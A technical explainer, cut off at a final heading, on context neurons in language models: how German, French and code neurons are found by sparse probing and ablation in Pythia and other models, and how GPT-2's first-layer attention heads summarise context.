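# Context neurons for language and domain, and the n-gram circuits that depend on them

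## Background: how a language model predicts the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The likely continuations depend on the kind of text. For example, "Die" in English is a verb or the singular of "dice", and a full stop might well follow. In German it is the feminine and plural form of "the", so a noun should follow soon. Base64 is a scheme for writing binary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. "Die" can occur in it by chance, and almost any character can come next.

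Good prediction therefore depends on the kind of text as well as on the last few words. Researchers have found single units inside language models, usually called context neurons, that seem to help with this. For example, one might be active through nearly all of a German passage and inactive elsewhere. Understanding how a context neuron affects a prediction requires some knowledge of how the network makes predictions.

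### Tokens

A language model reads text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are entries in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has about 50,000 items for the models discussed here, and a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into them. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adding each merged piece as a new entry until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. The splits can be odd. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. "Eiffel Tower" takes four tokens: "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower".

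The merges depend on the sample. If the sample is mostly English, German words tend to break into more pieces than English ones, and words in other scripts can break into even more. Computers usually store a plain Latin letter as one byte, an Arabic or Hebrew letter as two and most Chinese characters as three. A multi-byte character with no merged entry in the vocabulary becomes two or three tokens, none of which is a character by itself. Every Hebrew letter has the same first byte, so the token for that byte identifies the script but not the letter.

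### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

The models in this report are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far the residual stream. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, and a later layer can use what an earlier one added even with several layers in between.

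The model has two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position $i$, each of its heads computes weights $A_{ij}$ over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a linear function of the residual stream at position $j$. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same function to every position separately, so it moves no information between positions. The vector for "Die" can therefore contain information about the German words before it only if an attention layer put it there.

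An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each one computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream vector $x$ at the current position:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

It then adds $a \, w_{\text{out}}$ back to the stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output vector. The input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ determines which pattern the neuron responds to, and the bias $b$ sets how strong the match must be. (The model also rescales $x$ before computing the activation, but this matters little here.) The nonlinearity $\sigma$ is usually GELU, a smooth curve that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. ReLU, a simpler alternative, is $\max(0, \cdot)$.

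The nonlinearity lets a neuron detect combinations. Suppose the stream contains one signal for "Eiffel" and another for "Tower", each of size 1 when present. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Gurnee and colleagues use this to model how an MLP layer might look up facts. In this example, the neuron's output vector could add the information "in Paris" to the stream.

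Individual neurons are natural things to examine because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's number separately. The 512 or more coordinates of the residual stream are not, because one could rotate that whole space and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it without changing the model's predictions.

### Logits, loss and n-grams

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at each position with one vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result, $u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}}$, is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

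$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

Because contributions to the residual stream add up, the product $w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t$ gives a neuron's direct effect on the logit of token $t$. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It requires only the model's weights, not any text, but it misses the effects the neuron has through other neurons.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts a text. The loss on one token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. The loss on a token is 0.69 when $p$ is one half, 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred, and about 10.8 when the model spreads probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, which is roughly where an untrained model starts. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

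Much of the early progress comes from learning n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. In a bigram the first token predicts the second, as "Barack" predicts "Obama"; in a trigram the first two predict the third. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, which can only look up an embedding and compute logits from it, can at best reproduce bigram statistics. Predicting from trigrams requires attention to fetch the earlier token, and storing them takes capacity. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams. Most never occur, but the useful ones still far outnumber the neurons of a small model.

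### Ablation

Researchers ablate a neuron to learn what it contributes. They replace its activation with a fixed value on every token and measure how much the loss rises. The choice of value matters. Gurnee and colleagues use zero, which can remove both the part of the activation that varies and any constant offset that later layers may depend on. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, prefer the neuron's mean over some reference text, which keeps the offset and removes only the part that varies. For a neuron that responds to German, they use its mean on English, so that during a German passage the rest of the network receives from this neuron roughly what it would receive in English.

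Papers often report the rise in loss from ablating a neuron as a percentage of the original loss. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.2, that is a 10% rise, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token has dropped by about 18%. A large rise is good evidence that the model uses the neuron. A small rise is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender or occupation and ablated them one at a time, with very little effect on the model's ability to name those facts. Other units may have carried the same information, or the neurons may only have responded to facts that the model had already computed elsewhere.

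### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons in language models are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one kind of input, but most are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated kinds. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The main proposed explanation is superposition. A feature here means any recognisable property of the input, though the term has no agreed definition. On this view, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

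Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere, and an active one also registers at about 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour. A nonlinearity can filter out this weak false signal if few features are active at once, which is why the network can keep more features when they are rarer.

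The toy network did not show how far this carries over to real models, but Gurnee and colleagues found an example in one. Three neurons in the same layer each fire on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, and the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. N-grams suit this arrangement unusually well because only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given token. Common features may need cleaner directions of their own, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. A document's language is present on every token, so if any property has its own neuron, language is a reasonable candidate.

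A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four equally likely inputs A, B, C and D are each followed by their own token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for a loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training will favour the polysemantic solution, even though no feature directions overlap.

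### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one can try to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train, once the language model is finished, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, $x$ is the vector of a layer's neuron activations at one token. The encoder works out how strongly each dictionary feature $i$ is present:

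$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases, and $d_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i f_i(x)$. The penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Without this sparsity, a vector of 512 numbers could not determine thousands of unknowns.

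Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They studied a dictionary with 4,096 features in the most detail. Like a neuron, a dictionary feature has an activation on every token and an output direction, so we can check which texts activate it and which next tokens it makes more likely.

An autoencoder's training objective does not measure whether its features are meaningful, and Bricken and colleagues concede that they found no satisfactory single number to show whether an autoencoder had worked. The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this splitting as a known failure mode, along with features that never fire, duplicate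 features, and dictionaries that differ between random starts. A feature from one dictionary is best treated as a guess about the model and checked by ablation.

### The Pythia models

The best-studied context neuron responds to German and is in the smallest of the Pythia models, which were built for this sort of research. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of text. They trained a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Every model in a set received the same data in the same order. The tokenizer's vocabulary also comes from the Pile. Biderman and colleagues describe the Pile as an English-language collection, but it includes European Parliament proceedings in many languages, and experiments on German neurons take their test passages from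 those proceedings.

Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and training ran for 143,000 steps. Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints (saved copies) of each model, at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step. Some papers number checkpoints by their place in this list, which makes early training look longer than it was. Counting from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 11 is step 1,000. From checkpoint 11 on, the checkpoint number minus ten gives the step in thousands.

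In March 2023, Biderman and colleagues replaced a preliminary version of the suite that lacked the early checkpoints. Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiments on the preliminary version, so their neuron numbers may not match those in the current models.

Pythia 70M has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 12,288, which is few enough to test one by one. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 524,288. About 19 million of Pythia 70M's parameters are in the layers, and the rest are in the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The model is weak, scoring 18.5% on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, compared with 70.5% for the 12-billion-parameter model.

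One design choice affects everything that follows. In the original transformer layout each MLP layer comes after an attention layer and receives its output. In Pythia the two run side by side on the same input:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

(The tokenizer and this parallel layout also distinguish an earlier open model from GPT-3, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022).) Because of the parallel layout, the MLP in layer 0 receives only the embedding of the current token. Its neurons take the same values on the token "Die" in a German sentence as in an English one, and they cannot detect n-grams longer than one token. Neurons can respond to earlier tokens only from layer 1 onward.

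## What a context neuron is and how one is found

Gurnee and colleagues describe a context feature as a property that holds for all or most of the tokens in a stretch of text, such as "is French" or "is Python code". A context neuron is a single MLP neuron that is active on approximately those tokens and inactive elsewhere. No one has found a neuron that matches a human category exactly, so researchers have to decide how many exceptions to tolerate.

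Gurnee and colleagues expected context neurons to exist because context features, unlike n-grams, are poor candidates for superposition. Several context features can be active at once, as in a passage quoted from a German legal document, and overlapping directions interfere most when their features are active together. To test this, they needed a way to search thousands of neurons for the one that best matches a given feature.

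### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as the language of a text. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that label. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows little about which neurons carry the information. A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, so with $k = 1$ it uses only one.

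To look for language neurons, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28,084 passages of up to 512 tokens from the European Parliament proceedings, in nine languages: Swedish, Portuguese, German, English, French, Spanish, Greek, Italian and Dutch. They cut each passage from a random point in its document, since the opening might give away the speaker's country. They then ran the model on every passage and averaged each neuron's activation over the passage's $T$ tokens:

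$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}$$

This step, called mean aggregation, reduces a passage to one number per neuron, or 2,048 numbers for each layer of Pythia 70M.

The next step is to choose the neuron. One simple score for neuron $j$ is the difference between its average on French passages and its average on all the others:

$$s_j = \text{mean}_{\text{French}}(\bar a_j) - \text{mean}_{\text{other}}(\bar a_j)$$

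For $k = 1$, the researcher takes the neuron with the highest score. Larger values of $k$ are harder, because the best group of five may not be the five best individual neurons, and a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues compared several methods, including one that searches for the provably best group but stops after a minute. Averaged over all their features and models, the simple score did as well as this search at finding single neurons and took about 0.3 seconds instead of 53.

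Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the chosen neuron, which gives the probability that a passage is French as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \bar a_j + c)}}$$

where training sets $w$ and $c$. With a single neuron this amounts to a threshold. If $w$ is positive, the probe labels a passage French whenever $\bar a_j$ exceeds $-c/w$. They measured how well the threshold worked on passages that they had kept out of the training, and repeated the procedure for every layer.

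The same procedure works for other labels. For programming languages, they used files from the code-sharing site GitHub, and for document types they used the part of the Pile that a document came from, such as Wikipedia, court opinions or US patents.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the test set has 90 passages, ten in each of the nine languages, and the probe is meant to identify the French ones. The neuron's average activation exceeds the threshold on twelve passages, nine French and three Italian.

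| | Above threshold | Below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| French | 9 | 1 |
| Not French | 3 | 77 |

Precision is the share of the passages above the threshold that really are French, here $9/12 = 0.75$. Recall is the share of the French passages that the threshold catches, $9/10 = 0.9$. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 + 0.9} \approx 0.82$$

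Accuracy would be less informative than F1. The threshold classifies 86 of the 90 passages correctly, or 96%, but a probe that never labelled anything French would get 89%, even though its recall and F1 would be zero.

Gurnee and colleagues also use precision and recall as clues to what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or that its feature is broader than the label, such as all Romance languages for a neuron labeled "French". Low recall with high precision suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns.

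An F1 score needs a baseline. In their comparison, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.57 on average, and the best single neuron scored 0.83. The score also depends on the mix of texts in the test. If the neuron in the example were tested on ten French passages and only ten others, drawn from the same eight languages, it would on average misclassify fewer than one of the others as French, and its F1 would rise to about 0.93 without any change in the neuron.

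Mean aggregation loses information too. If a quarter of the tokens in a French text are nouns, a neuron that fires at strength 3 only on French nouns has the same average activation, 0.75, as a neuron that fires at 0.75 on every French token. Only the second is a context neuron, but a probe trained on averages cannot separate them. Once a probe has picked out a neuron, the researcher has to look at its activation token by token.

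### The French, Go and patent neurons

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the activations of a French neuron, a neuron for the programming language Go, and a neuron for US patent office documents on individual tokens inside and outside each neuron's context. Each neuron was active almost only inside its context. An appendix gives 21 further examples.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts, which is a more demanding test. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model fires on it only in Go code. Since the token is the same in every language, the neuron must be responding to something about the surrounding text. They suggest that one function of context neurons is to separate uses of a token that look identical.

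A neuron can track a context without affecting the model's predictions, so they also ablated each neuron by setting its activation to zero on every token. The loss rose in the matching context and hardly changed in the others. Ablating one neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss by an average of 8% per French passage, which is large for one neuron out of 12,288. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Zero-ablation can also remove a constant offset, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since the offset would be present in every context and removing it should have raised the loss in all of them.

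Context neurons are mostly in the middle layers. The Go neuron is in layer 6 of 16, and the German neuron in Pythia 70M, discussed in a later section, is in layer 3 of 6. Layer 0 of a Pythia model cannot contain one, since its neurons receive only the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found that roughly the first quarter of the layers contains many polysemantic neurons that detect short word combinations, along with patterns in the weights that they associate with superposition.

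This placement may be specific to the Pythia models or to the method. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found language-specific neurons concentrated in the upper layers, with a second group near the bottom in one model. They selected neurons by a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable.

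### Neurons for tokens, scripts and countries

Several other kinds of unit can look like a language neuron. The simplest is a neuron for one common token. "Der" is frequent in German and rare in English, so a neuron that fired only on "der" would have a higher average activation on German passages than on English ones and might do quite well on a probe. Token-by-token activations would reveal the difference, because the neuron would be inactive on every other token.

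Script is harder to separate from language. Of the nine languages in the parliamentary data, only Greek has its own alphabet. A neuron that responds to Greek letters would therefore score as well as one that responds to the Greek language, and the dataset has no passages that could be used to distinguish them.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the difference by changing the script and leaving the words alone. They took sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese and converted them to Latin letters automatically. They then looked for language-specific units, meaning both neurons and sparse autoencoder features, in the original and the converted text. Their measure, like Namazifard and Galke's, is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each unit, it takes the fraction of tokens in each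 language on which the unit is active, scales these fractions to sum to one, and computes their entropy:

$$\text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p'_{j,k} \ln p'_{j,k}$$

Here $p'_{j,k}$ is the scaled fraction for unit $j$ and language $k$. A unit that is equally active in three languages has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, while one with scaled fractions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.64. A low entropy means the unit is active mostly in a few languages. Namazifard and Galke, for example, keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

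In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, Verma and colleagues found that converting text to Latin letters changed most of the selected units, which suggests that those units were not responding to the language itself. They measured overlap as the number of units selected for both versions divided by the number selected for either, and it was typically below 0.3. Even Hindi in Latin letters with accents and Hindi in Latin letters without them activated largely separate sets. The units for converted text also had almost no overlap with those for English. When the researchers instead kept the script and shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

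The overlap figures probably exaggerate the separation somewhat, because a unit that just misses the cut-off on one version of the text counts as no match. Still, changing the script had a much larger effect than destroying the grammar, so a unit that a researcher has labelled "Hindi" may well be a unit for Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script. This is much less of a concern for German and French in the parliamentary data, because both share their alphabet with most of the other languages there.

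A unit that responds to mentions of a country can also be mistaken for one that responds to its language. Neuronpedia, a website that documents individual features inside language models, labels one sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, "references to German-related entities". The feature makes "Bundesliga", "Chancellor" and "Munich" more likely as the next token, and all three belong in English text about Germany. Another language model wrote that label, and a second model's explanation, occurrences of the word "German", seems at least as plausible, since the token the feature boosts most is "shepherd". By contrast, a feature that Neuronpedia describes as active on common German function words boosts "noch", "nur" and "nicht" ("still", "only" and "not").

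Namazifard and Galke tried to separate language neurons from culture neurons. They selected language neurons using Wikipedia text and culture neurons using proverbs, survey answers, stories and similar material covering six cultures, then removed the language neurons from the culture list. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8b, ablating the remaining neurons caused about 76% as much damage on culturally relevant text as ablating the full list.

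That suggests some separation, but the design cannot establish that the remaining neurons respond to culture. One of their items for German culture, "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"), is also an ordinary German sentence. The two lists come from different kinds of writing, so a neuron for German proverbs or German survey answers could easily appear on only one. Gurnee and colleagues met the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. When they probed for the names of athletes, they found neurons that respond to a whole sport, but the one for ice hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

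### Comments, names, quotations and related languages

Many of the code neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found do not fire inside code comments. A comment in a Go file is usually written in English, and the tokens likely to come next are English words. Not firing there is an error if the label covers the whole file, but not if the label is "text that follows the rules of Go". Gurnee and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of each code file to avoid licence notices, which are also in English, but their probes still did worst on HTML and XML, which contain a lot of plain text.

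The French neuron also fires on French names in English sentences, and on other tokens strongly linked to France, so it does not respond to exactly what a linguist would call French. This might be useful for prediction, since other French words are probably more common near a French name.

When an English article quotes French, the passage is English but the quoted tokens are French. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a minimal version of this mixture in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They wrote Spanish sentences ending in a noun and replaced the noun with its French or Korean equivalent. The Spanish feature was more active on the foreign noun than when that noun stood alone, but less active than on a Spanish noun in the same place. The feature for the noun's own language became less active.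 Both effects were larger for French than for Korean.

So these features respond to both the current token and the text before it, and their activation can take intermediate values. Deng and colleagues used only five sentences per language, and tested a single foreign noun rather than a quotation. In a long French quotation, the preceding words would also be French, so the French feature would probably recover, but they did not test this.

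Related languages are harder to separate. According to *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), the neurons that LAPE selects in a 7-billion-parameter model for South-East Asian languages overlap strongly between Indonesian and Malay. French, Italian and Portuguese share some neurons, and so do Chinese and Japanese, which have many written characters in common. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. Ablating French features noticeably raised the loss on Spanish text in some layers but barely changed it on Japanese text.

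A unit like this may be better described as a Romance-language unit, and whether a probe reveals that depends on its negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues trained their French probe to separate French from Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so a neuron for all Romance languages would have had low precision, but it would have looked like a perfect French neuron if every negative example had been English.

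### Why monosemanticity is hard to prove

Gurnee and colleagues think their context neurons are monosemantic, but say proving it is extremely difficult. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single feature. They call a neuron faceted rather than polysemantic if it fires on several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. They concede that this distinction is subjective. A neuron that fires on both French text and French names would presumably count as faceted.

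Rare features are a greater problem. Suppose a French neuron also fires on an unrelated phrase that appears once in ten million tokens. A random sample of a million tokens would probably not contain the phrase, so averages computed from that sample would not show that the neuron responds to it.

A neuron can have a high F1 score for a feature and still often fire on other text. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it fired. Most of the others were section titles. These barely affected the score because the negative examples were random tokens, where section titles are rare.

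Researchers usually interpret a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but this can mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in BERT, a language model from Google. In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they described events with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the units in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

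Their units were coordinates of the model's final output vector. These have no nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect each one to be meaningful than there is for an MLP neuron. Randomly chosen directions produced convincing patterns about as often, 82% of the time compared with 80% for the coordinates. But an MLP neuron's strongest examples can also mislead. For one neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, Gurnee and colleagues looked at the twenty strongest examples in 10 billion tokens. In sixteen of them, it fired on the "he" in German words that begin "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). A reader of that list would think the neuron detects a German word, but in a broader sample it fired on a large variety of unrelated phrases.

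Scores that rely on the strongest examples have a related weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on the measures researchers use to judge whether a description fits a neuron. F1 passed, but correlation computed on a mixture of top and random examples did not. Even a good measure cannot make up for a narrow dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the strongest examples from kinds of text where one would not expect any French.

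To find the German neuron, Quirke and colleagues took 10,000 activation values from German text and 10,000 from English, all from the European Parliament proceedings. They fitted a threshold for each neuron on 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. The best neuron reached an F1 of 0.97, so it separates German from English very well in parliamentary debate, but the test didn't cover other kinds of text.

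The test contained no Dutch, which is closely related to German and shares some common words with it, including "die". A neuron that fired on both German and Dutch would have passed, and so would one that fired on anything except English. The proceedings contain Dutch, so this would be easy to check. The test also contained no informal German. The neuron might be weaker on text messages, dialect or German typed without umlauts, or it might respond partly to the formal style of the debates.

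F1 also depends on the balance of the test set. On equal amounts of German and English, an F1 of 0.97 could mean that the neuron passes the threshold on 97% of German tokens and 3% of English ones. If German made up only one token in a thousand of a larger collection, and the 3% error rate held for everything else, then in every thousand tokens about one would be German and over the threshold, and about thirty would be over it without being German. A stricter threshold would remove many of these errors. The error rate on other text could also be much lower or higher than 3%, but a test on equal amounts of German and English can't show which.

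## How a model works out what kind of text it is reading

Probing can find a neuron that is active on German, but it doesn't show why the neuron's input depends on the language. An MLP neuron receives only the vector at its own position, so attention heads must first bring in evidence from earlier tokens. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied this process in GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and 3,072 neurons. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 runs each MLP layer after the attention layer, so even its first-layer neurons can respond to earlier tokens.

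In Gibson's account, six heads in the first layer average over roughly the last 50 tokens. Each token contributes a nearly fixed positive or negative amount to a given neuron's input, and the neuron receives the weighted average of these contributions.

### Separating position from content

An attention head computes a query vector $q$ from the current position $n$ and a key vector $k_i$ from each position $i$ up to and including $n$. The score for position $i$ is $q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one.

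GPT-2 represents position by adding a learned vector for each place in the text to the embedding of the token there. In the first layer, the key is therefore approximately the sum of a part that depends only on the position, $P_i$, and a part that depends on the token, $E_{x_i}$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the weight on position $i$ splits into two factors:

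$$A_i \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i \; c(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{pos}_j \; c(x_j)}$$

The content term $c(t) = e^{q \cdot E_t/\sqrt{d}}$ measures how strongly the head favours token $t$, wherever it appears. The positional kernel $\text{pos}_i$ is the softmax of the position scores alone. It gives the weight that position $i$ would receive if every token were the same. If $c$ is 2 for "colour" and 1 for "of", the head gives "colour" twice the weight that "of" would get in the same position.

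The split is only approximate because GPT-2 rescales each vector to a standard length before computing the key, and the original length depends on both the token and the position. But the token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the length of the position vector changes slowly with position, so Gibson could replace the true length with approximations that keep position and content separate.

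To check the result, Gibson compared the approximate weights with the true ones on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) was typically about 0.05, so the approximation puts about 5% of the attention on the wrong positions.

The twelve kernels have three shapes. Some concentrate on the last few tokens, some are almost even over the whole text, and some decay slowly with distance. An earlier blog post by Gibson, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, assigns roles to the heads. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens and help to detect n-grams. Heads 1 and 5 attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the role of head 11 is unclear. The other six, heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, summarise context with kernels that decay over about 50 tokens.

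### Why the denominators are stable

The denominator in the formula makes attention hard to analyse because it includes every token in the text, so changing one word changes the weight on all the others. If the denominator were a constant, each token's weight would depend only on the token itself and its position.

The denominator is a weighted average of the content terms, with the kernel as the weights, and an average over many tokens tends not to vary much. Suppose we draw the tokens independently from some distribution, such as the word frequencies of English news. Then

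$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j \text{pos}_j \, c(x_j)\Big) = \text{Var}(c) \sum_j \text{pos}_j^2$$

If a head divides its attention equally among $m$ tokens, the last sum is $m \times (1/m)^2 = 1/m$. If the content terms have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of about 0.22 for a head that covers 5 tokens and about 0.07 for one that covers 50. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the denominator differs from its mean by 0.2 or more in the 50-token case is at most one in eight.

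A stable denominator therefore requires a broad kernel and content terms that vary little between tokens. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but head 9 attends fairly evenly to all words, while head 6 favours keywords over stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), so the denominator of head 6 varies more.

Words in real text are not independent draws, because words on the same topic cluster together. Gibson therefore also measured the denominators directly on 1,000 OpenWebText texts, with "the" as the current token. The denominators stayed near a central value to varying degrees. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, which treat stop words differently from other words.

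The calculation explains why the denominator should be stable within one kind of text, but not why news and recipes should have similar denominators, since their word frequencies differ. Gibson's earlier post suggests that this similarity doesn't require special training, because if the content terms were random, their average would be about the same in any text.

The denominators are unstable near the beginning of a text. GPT-2's input starts with a special marker token that has a very large content term. This token takes up much of these heads' attention for about the first 50 tokens, so their summary of the context is weaker there.

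### Six heads as one weighted sum

When a head attends to a token, it adds a vector to the current position that depends on that token. The dot product of this vector with a neuron's input vector measures how far the token pushes the neuron's input up or down. If the denominators are constants, we can calculate the push for each token in the vocabulary in advance and add it up over the six heads. Gibson calls the result the contextual circuit:

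$$\text{context}_j \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{pos}_i \; g_j(x_i), \qquad g_j(t) = \sum_{h \in H} \frac{c_h(t) \; \big(v_h(t) \cdot w_j\big)}{D_h \; s}$$

The symbols are:

- $\text{context}_j$ is the total that the six heads add to the input of neuron $j$ at the current position, before the nonlinearity.
- $H$ is the set of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.
- $\text{pos}_i$ is a single kernel that stands in for all six, namely their median.
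- $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $g_j(t)$ is the contribution of token $t$ to neuron $j$.
- $c_h(t)$ is the content term of token $t$ for head $h$.
- $v_h(t)$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream when it attends fully to token $t$.
- $w_j$ is the input vector of neuron $j$.
- $D_h$ is the denominator of head $h$, which the formula treats as a constant.
- $s$ is the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before the MLP layer, also treated as a constant.

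$D_h$ depends on what text the model typically reads, so the weights alone do not determine it. Gibson measured it on one "calibration text" with an average share of stop words. The current token also affects $c_h$, so Gibson fixed it as "the", in the middle of GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

After that, $g_j$ is a table of fixed numbers, one for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The formula leaves out the neuron's bias, the current token's own embedding and the output of the other six heads, all of which are also part of the neuron's full input.

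### An example with ten tokens

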